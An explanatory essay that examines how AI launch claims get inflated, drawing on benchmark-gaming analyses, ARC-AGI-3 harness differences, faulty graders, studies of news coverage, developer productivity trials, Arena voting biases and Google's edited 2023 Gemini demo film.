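Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for inflation that an ordinary re-test would miss. They put models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

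A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. By this measure, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year.

To test for benchmark gaming, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks that labs had advertised and once from ten that they hadn't, all created since 2024. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which they describe as two months of progress. That is about right at 0.689 units a year, the rate they estimate for the period since spring 2024. At 0.55 units a year, the gap is a little over two and a half months.

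Chance could produce such a gap, since any two groups of benchmarks will differ somewhat. To test this, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the gap, repeating this 100 times for each benchmark that could serve as the fixed point of the scale. The share of random divisions that gave a gap at least as large as the real one (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so gaps this large arose by chance fairly often.

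The result doesn't rule out inflated scores, because the test used so few benchmarks that it would often miss a real effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that only a large gap, equal to about four to six months of progress, would have passed the usual 5% threshold.

The definition of an advertised benchmark also weakens the test. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight labs had published a score on it at least once, so one that a single lab mentioned in passing counts the same as SWE-bench Verified. They also mostly left out models heavily tuned for a single benchmark, which is sensible for measuring general progress but removes some of the clearest cases of gaming.

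The equation can detect inflation from test preparation only when the preparation helps some models more than others, such as newer models more than older ones. If every lab prepared equally well for the advertised tests, all the scores on them would rise together, and the result would be the same as if those tests were easier.

Google DeepMind, which had an interest in the result, paid for the study and employed two of its five authors. However, the code is public, and the paper reports the gap and the p-values, so readers can draw a less reassuring conclusion than the paper does.

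### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it needs no more moves than a typical person.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark in November 2026 with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, and both scores are accurate.

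The setups differ in what the model can retain. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised this setup in July for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two features used in its own products to keep the reasoning and summarise old material. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

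ARC Prize replied that it used the same conditions for everyone to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It later accepted that OpenAI's setup answered a legitimate question too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard setup, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The adapter raised them to between 96.7% and 99.9% by letting the model use its memory, and every adapted run cost less than its standard counterpart.

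OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra led with an adapted score of 99.9%. That score isn't inflated in the sense used here, because ARC Prize confirmed it independently and customers get the same features in OpenAI's products. But a reader who set it beside GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would have compared two different tests. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, an improvement still large enough to headline the announcement.

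Outside developers can also raise scores by changing the setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had two Claude models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. They used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Because of these second tries, the 99% slightly overstates the method's performance, though they disclosed this rule.

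### When the grader is wrong

Graders sometimes reject correct answers, and this matters more for stronger models. If a model gets almost everything right, a few faulty answer keys may account for most of its apparent mistakes, but they account for only a small share when a model fails half the questions.

On SWE-bench Pro, engineers working with OpenAI judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. Some have tests that reject correct work because they require details missing from the task description. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Correcting the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a published score.

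*TheoPhysEval* (2026), released in October, contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, written by experts. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. An error in the answer key could account for the one miss. One wrongly rejected answer on this test would lower a model's score by two percentage points, more than the average excess in Epoch's GPQA comparison.

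Contamination can't explain the result, because the problems were unpublished and no model could have memorised the answers. *TheoPhysEval* tests well-defined calculations, so it gives little evidence of how well a model can choose what to work on.

### Levels and rankings

How much announced scores are inflated depends mostly on the kind of test. When labs and outsiders test the same model on the same science questions, the labs' scores are about one point higher, and the true difference may be zero. Programming scores are less reliable. The six-point gap for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may come from differences in setup, and SWE-bench Verified scores combine points gained from memorized answers with points lost to faulty tests. The 15-point gap for o3 arose because OpenAI announced the score of a system it didn't sell.

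Inflation of a point or two hardly affects rankings. On GPQA, Epoch's scores put all eight models in the same order as the announced scores did, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, whose announced scores were less than half a point apart. Such a close pair could easily have changed places by chance, but the clusters at the top and bottom are reliable.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best and third-best models in September 2026 were 0.8 points apart, or four tasks. The tasks they passed included dozens of flawed ones, so nobody can tell which model was the better programmer. Ho and colleagues found that the ten leading models were within about 0.2 units of one another. If preparing for advertised tests gave one lab 0.12 units more than its rivals, that lab could move up several places, but an equal gain for every lab would leave the ranking unchanged.

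A change of setup can reverse which model ranks first, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each have truthfully claimed first place on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but in the standard setup Fable 5.2 led by 79% to 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Fable 5.2's score in the standard setup.

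## Studies of news coverage

Labs can truthfully report several different scores for one model, so what readers learn depends on which score a reporter repeats and how the reporter presents it. Critics say that the press mostly passes on the flattering ones. Researchers have tested a broader complaint, that news about AI is too enthusiastic, by collecting articles and classifying what they contain. This method, called content analysis, measures how writers describe AI but can't show whether they are right, since an enthusiastic article may be accurate.

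### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept the 208 articles that a news database listed under AI and that discussed it in the title or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students then recorded 40 features of each article.

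The students noted every benefit and drawback of AI in an article, whether the writer presented it as certain or only possible. They also looked for "hype language", meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations, such as comparing AI to electricity or fire, and for disappointment language, which described AI as falling short of earlier hopes. Vicsek and colleagues would call a period a hype only if it had plenty of hype language and the number of articles was rising.

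Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment language, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and was connected to people in industry with a stake in the product. More than half the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, while only five mentioned massive job losses. The number of articles had fallen since 2019. Vicsek and colleagues therefore conclude that the coverage shows mild disappointment, with expectations still more positive than negative.

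This is good evidence that leading newspapers don't always exaggerate. But it covers three newspapers that may be more critical than most, in a quiet year that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared.

### Whom reporters quote

About three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company. Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the product discussed, which they defined to include university researchers who had built a system as well as firms that sold one.

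| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles relied entirely on people with a stake. The difference in tone is large, but quoting outsiders may not cause it. A reporter describing a new product will naturally call its maker, while one investigating a biased algorithm will call the people it harmed, so the subject may determine both the sources and the tone. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, drawbacks dominated in 38% of those in the *New York Times* but only 7% of those in the *Wall Street Journal*.

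British coverage also relied heavily on industry. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets for the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*. They found that more sources came from industry than from any other group. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

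Product news is also prominent in Brazil. For *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), Hernandes and Corsi used software to sort 3,560 articles from 2023 and 2024 by topic. They classed 23% as about products, such as phones, processors and new chatbots, and 31% as about AI at work. The British and Brazilian percentages aren't comparable, because an article about AI at work may also have started with a company's announcement.

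### Coverage after ChatGPT

To find what drove the excitement about ChatGPT, Bareis examined the websites of six chatbot companies, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Four themes recurred. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge; OpenAI, for example, invited users on its page to "Ask me anything". Reporters focused on chatbots' uncanny behaviour and described a battle between technology giants. Prominent figures predicted either salvation or catastrophe.

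Bareis found that the *Times* used the battle metaphor more than the companies' chief executives did, so the press was not just repeating what companies told it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

Bareis chose the 86 articles from several hundred search results for their focus on what chatbots can do, and interpreted them closely without counting anything. The study therefore identifies themes but doesn't show how common they were. One of its examples of overdone praise, Bill Gates's 2023 statement that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet, sounds much less extravagant now.

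A larger study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), found that coverage became more worried after ChatGPT's release. It examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. A program labelled the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 38% to 45%.

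Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

Earlier coverage had been much more positive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study in which 86% of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021 presented AI positively. But news about science is usually positive. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) analysed about two million news articles on science with three language models, and all three classified most of the articles as positive. A study would therefore have to compare AI coverage with other coverage in the same newspapers to show that reporters favour AI in particular.

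Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, made such a comparison for 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to assess the tone and implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024. For comparison, they did the same for 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about something else.

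About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, but 41% of the North American comparison articles on other subjects were negative. Cautionary lessons were 15 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI. This difference shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' generally negative tone. The two language models often assigned different keywords to an article's lesson, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

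### The missing study of launches

These studies cover AI news in general, while the critics' argument is mostly about launches. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that almost any technology column has another article about a new model's abilities, and that benchmarks now also serve as advertisements. Yet no one seems to have published a content analysis of launch or leaderboard stories in 2025 or 2026.

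Such a study would be fairly easy. Researchers could compare the company's announcement, the first day's stories and later independent tests for each of a hundred launches. They could count how often reporters dropped a qualification, as Beebom did with Meta's phrase about an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick.

They could also count how many people read the first report and how many saw a correction, which none of the content analyses described here did. Simon Willison put his correction about Maverick in the original post, where new readers would find it, but earlier readers would have had to return to the post to see it.

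### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

Health researchers have done the kind of comparison that is missing for AI launches. Their results come from universities and medical journals, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the underlying research papers and 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, making stronger claims of cause from a study that had found only a correlation, or drawing conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells.

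| | Advice | Cause | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories that exaggerated, if the release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Odds ratio | 6.5 | 20 | 56 |
| Exaggerated releases that got any coverage | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that got any coverage | 52% | 50% | 43% |

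An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. For claims about cause, 81% means odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18% means odds of about 0.22 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 20. This makes the difference sound larger than it is, because the first group of stories was only 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate. The association is still very strong, and it suggests that most of the exaggeration began with the universities rather than with reporters. But a press officer and a reporter might exaggerate an exciting finding independently, so the association isn't proof.

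The last two rows show that exaggerated releases got coverage about 7 percentage points more often in each category, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Sumner and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that exaggeration increased coverage. However, their margins of error are also consistent with an increase of 20 points or more.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. It again found strong associations for claims about cause and about humans, but not for advice. Exaggerated releases again got slightly more coverage, by 12, 1 and 9 points, and again none of the differences was significant. The paper also cites a Dutch study of 129 releases, in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage,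 a barely significant result.

In all six British comparisons, exaggerated releases got more coverage. If the six differences were independent, their weighted average would be a gain of about 7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 14. Some releases count in more than one category, so the differences are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger. Exaggeration probably brings a university a small gain in coverage or none.

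*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial in which nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 draft releases. For randomly chosen drafts, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, adding a sentence about whether the study could show causation, or both. The press offices could accept or refuse the suggestions.

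When press release drafts were chosen because their claims matched the evidence, 56% of the news headlines based on them also matched it, compared with 52% for the other drafts. The difference was small but significant. In both groups, 55% of the releases got news coverage.

The trial could hardly have detected a drop in coverage caused by cautious wording, so that equal share doesn't prove that caution has no effect on coverage. Many press offices had already become more careful before the researchers made any suggestions, and they refused many of the suggestions. Among releases about correlational studies, 91% had suitably cautious main claims in the group with suggestions and 82% in the group without. Even if cautious wording had cut a release's chance of coverage by 20 percentage points, the two groups would have differed by only about 2 points.

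Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final wording, which gives up the benefit of randomisation. News headlines fitted the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. A caveat about cause appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one, and almost never otherwise. Releases with a caveat were also covered more often (66% against 52%). The caveat may not have caused the extra coverage, because press officers may have been more willing to add one when they already expected a lot of interest.

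The findings about wording probably carry over to AI, since reporters in both fields work from announcements, but the findings about coverage may not. Nearly half of the universities' releases got no coverage, whereas a major lab can count on coverage of a new flagship model even if its announcement is modest. If exaggeration helps such a lab, it does so through a bolder headline or more prominent placement, which the health studies did not measure. A small start-up, much like the universities, cannot count on coverage.

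Health reporters can also check claims against a peer-reviewed research paper. In an AI launch, the company usually writes both the announcement and the technical report behind it.

### Deadlines, embargoes and access

Reporters have practical reasons to stay close to an announcement. Sumner and colleagues attribute exaggeration largely to universities' self-promotion and to the pressure on journalists to produce more copy in less time. Hernandes and Corsi add that specialist reporters are expensive and therefore rare. In Brazil and other countries whose newsrooms have shrunk, editors assign technical subjects to generalists, who tend to write less critically.

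Companies often give reporters an announcement early under an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. Reporters get time to read and ask questions, but they generally have only the company's material to work from. When the embargo ends, everyone publishes at once, which puts a reporter who waits for independent tests even further behind.

Reporters who fear losing interviews and early access to models may write more mildly, even if nobody threatens them. This effect is very hard to measure because a content analysis covers only the articles that reporters wrote. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes research arguing that mainstream media in Canada were reluctant to cover AI controversies, partly because the country was promoting its AI industry as a national priority.

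### The market for sceptical stories

Newspapers also publish sceptical articles. In the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the *New York Times* called IBM's Watson an example of "the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". Half of the *Washington Post*'s articles focused mainly on costs and 29% on benefits, while 58% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s focused mainly on benefits and 27% on costs. This roughly fits models of news demand, which predict that each paper will lean towards its own audience when readers disagree. None of these studies measured readership or revenue, so they can't show whether sceptical articles attract as many readers or earn as much as enthusiastic ones.

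Sceptical stories can also become outdated quickly. In June 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations" of AI. ChatGPT came out five months later. The article may have been right about the systems of that summer, but readers who took it as a forecast were poorly prepared for the next year.

Much of the hostile coverage after ChatGPT's release did not doubt AI's abilities. Ryazanov and colleagues found that among sentences about danger, the share describing a broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's claimed power for granted and so helps to advertise it. Bareis makes a similar charge against the 2023 open letters warning of human extinction, which were signed by several people who ran AI companies. Such warnings may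 still be correct even if they advertise a product.

An article reporting that a model fails at simple tasks lowers a reader's estimate of what AI can do, while one warning that the model could take over a power grid raises it. Counts of negative articles usually combine such doubt and alarm. Piper and Pearman's list of words typical of North American coverage, for example, includes both "skepticism" and "risk".

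## Experiments and surveys on users

Trials with programmers suggest that users often can't tell from experience how much an AI tool helps them. Exaggerated claims may therefore keep misleading people even after they try the model.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 experienced programmers who took part had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large (about 1.1 million lines of code) and had strict standards for new work.

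Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not change what counted as a task. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average. With AI allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models that spring.

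The results are easiest to read as the time needed, with AI, for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' belief was 22 percentage points too favourable. When they could use AI, their forecasts correlated at 0.64 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would take long, even though they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

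Screen recordings show that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could explain why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

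The trial was small, the developers recorded their own times, and their final belief comes from a question about the whole study. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had left out of the trial tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If AI helps most with such tasks, the trial overstated the slowdown.

Users can also underestimate AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot needed 56% less time, but participants estimated the gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). AI assistants are much better suited to a short, self-contained exercise like this than to a million-line codebase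 with unfamiliar conventions.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

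METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks for this reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

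The refusals show how much developers like the tools, but developers liked them in early 2025 too. Company records don't depend on volunteers who agree to give up AI, so they avoid this problem. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, their programmers added 30% more lines of code. The number of tasks the firms finished didn't rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase above 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the new code and sent more of it back.

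Another study found larger gains, which also shrank at later stages of development. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. Downloads of the resulting apps didn't rise to match. Programmers who judge AI by the code it helps them write are therefore judging it at the stage where it helps most.

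The gains may be greater inside AI labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the best of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. People who have learned to distrust enthusiastic users can therefore also underestimate AI.

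### How users rate their own gains

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question (METR, 2026). Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some unimportant work very quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that nobody needs and that would have taken a week without AI.

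Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That month was in the middle of the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown, but the two groups were different people doing different work, so the slowdown doesn't prove the respondents wrong. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

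Users can notice an AI tool's drawbacks without rating it lower overall. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey of engineers. Among those who described problems, 18% mentioned the time it takes to check AI output, and 21% mentioned the effort of prompting and steering. Those who mentioned either problem rated their productivity no lower than the others did. The question about hours saved also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so even accurate answers could add up to more time than a company saves.

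Comparing users' answers with logs doesn't settle whether AI has made them more productive. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of respondents said that it had. Logs showed that AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for other programmers. But Chen and Stratton's results show that extra code can add little to a firm's output.

### What wins a vote

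Programmers find out whether their code runs, but people comparing two chatbot answers often have nothing to check them against, so presentation could affect their judgment more.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, length and style each affected the vote. Accuracy mattered most. An average user would choose an answer that scored 7 over an otherwise similar one that scored 3 about 73% of the time.

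Among fairly good answers, length could outweigh accuracy. An answer that scored 10 for accuracy beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer beat an equally accurate one 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, one standard deviation longer means roughly three times as long. On Arena's scale, the advantage from that extra length is far larger than the gap between first and fourth place in mid-November. Voters who prefer longer answers aren't necessarily making a mistake, since those answers may also be more complete.

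Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. The estimate depends on their assumption that nobody prefers errors, and mistakes by the AI judge could make careful voters look indifferent to accuracy.

Confident wording made little difference when users voted between two answers. Tentative phrasing lowered an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 47.5%, and phrasing that the researchers' software classed as assertive lowered it to about 49%. About 45% of users would still have preferred the assertive version. These votes don't show how people respond to confident claims in a launch post, where they can't compare two versions.

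French voters also favour certain styles. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Winning answers tended to be longer, with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary. Each link was modest. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, or about a 53% chance in an otherwise even contest. In conversations with more than one exchange, its odds were only 3% higher. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the arena, acknowledges that some people may vote without reading both answers carefully.

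Arena's style adjustment is meant to remove such effects. It uses all the votes to estimate how much length and formatting usually help, and subtracts that from each model's rating. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and the extra length of its answers would normally be enough to win 60%, the two models' adjusted ratings would be equal.

When Zilinskas and colleagues turned on the formatting adjustment for the live French leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to first, and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. They then tested whether the adjustment made rankings agree better with seven capability benchmarks. Agreement fell slightly on all seven, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A stronger model may well write clearer, fuller answers, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. To separate style from quality, researchers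 would have to show people the same content in different styles, which neither of these studies did.

### The appeal of magic

People who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found this in data from several countries and in six further studies, although people surveyed for the paper expected the opposite. Less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The pattern changed for tasks that don't seem to require such qualities.

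Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and they suggest that explaining how AI works could reduce its appeal. This gives labs less reason to exaggerate capabilities than it may seem to, because differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain the link. A lab that wanted to attract these customers would therefore gain more from a film of a model writing a poem than from an extra five points on a benchmark. The six studies come from one team, and being willing to try a product is different from believing false claims about it.

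### How users spread claims

Users can spread an inflated impression of a model without anyone exaggerating. Suppose 10,000 people ask a new model to build a game from a single prompt, and one in a hundred gets something remarkable. If only those people post their results, other people will see 100 successes and no failures posted. This is a form of best-of-N submission in which the public selects the results.

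Claims about productivity spread in a similar way. *Vibe Coding* grades the evidence behind well-known ones. It rates the 2025 METR trial highly, but gives a low grade to a programmer's report of producing five times as much with one AI tool as with another, because it is one person's anecdote. It also gives a low grade to Google's statements that AI writes a growing share of its code, because the company disclosed no method. Even if that share is accurate, it may be a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done.

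Commentators often say that users exaggerate to gain professional status or because managers expect them to look advanced. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. Some companies can now see how much each engineer spends on AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* compares that spending in its title to lines of code, an old measure of productivity that programmers could raise by writing longer programs. An engineer whose manager rewarded heavy use would have a good reason to use AI more and to praise it. The inflated reports in METR's survey could have arisen without such pressure, since people can sincerely misjudge their own speed.

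### A wary public

Most Americans do not share the excitement about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports a poll in which 64% held that view and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

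As with hostile news coverage, much of this is alarm rather than doubt. In one of the polls that Our World in Data discusses, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) is a better test of what people think AI can do, because it asked the company's staff and US adults about AI's abilities. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

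If launch claims had badly misled the public about current systems, the public should have answered differently from the people who build them. The staff could share the public's errors, and Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the result is evidence against the idea that ordinary people believe whatever labs announce. They seem to be very skeptical of promises about the future, perhaps too skeptical given how quickly AI has advanced in 2026.

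### Who gains from believing too much

Users who find real uses for AI benefit from the tool itself, and would benefit just as much if it were described accurately. A user can benefit from the exaggeration only if the harm falls on someone else.

If AI makes work easier but slower, the employee benefits while the employer pays for the extra time. This can continue as long as nobody measures the work. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR calls this evidence weak. People who post striking demonstrations gain attention, probably for a few weeks at most, until a newer model makes the result look ordinary.

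Code reviewers and misled buyers are worse off from the start, and employers have seen little benefit so far. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey reported that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Profit is a slow and imperfect measure, since competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers, but firms that buy AI because of inflated claims have good reason to want more accurate ones.

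Users' enthusiasm may also fade. The software company Atlassian asks developers every year how much time AI saves them. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved greatly over that year, so the drop probably reflects more sober estimates or different respondents.

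## Launch claims that failed, and launch claims that held

Labs, reporters and users all respond to a launch within a few hours, so a detailed account of one can show how each group reacts to the others. But such accounts can't show how often labs inflate their claims, because people remember failures better than launches that went as announced. Suppose labs make 200 claims and badly inflate 20 of them. If people remember 60% of the inflated claims and 5% of the accurate ones, they will remember 12 failures and 9 successes. A list drawn from memory would then suggest that more than half of all claims were badly inflated, when only one in ten was.

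Lists of successes are also skewed, because labs announce the famous problems their models solve and rarely the ones on which the models made no progress. The cases below are all well known, so the proportion that failed is not a guide to how often launch claims fail in general.

### A film and ten old problems

Google announced the first Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute film. A person drew a duck, moved cups around and made hand signs, and a voice immediately commented on each. In its description of the film, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the model had worked from still images and typed prompts instead of live video and speech. Google gave the real prompts in a separate post for developers. For the scene in which the model seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, Google's staff had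 given it pictures of the three hand positions and typed a hint that it was a game.

Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, asked Google about the film and reported the difference the next day. By then the film had about a million views, according to TechCrunch's *Google's best Gemini demo was faked* (2023). Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and answers were real and that the film illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. He was defending it as a preview of future products, although it had been presented as showing what Gemini could already do. Shares in Google's parent company rose about 5% on the day of Olson's report, though investors were reacting to the whole launch, not just the film. Google began to offer live conversation about what a phone's camera shows in 2025, more than a year after the film.

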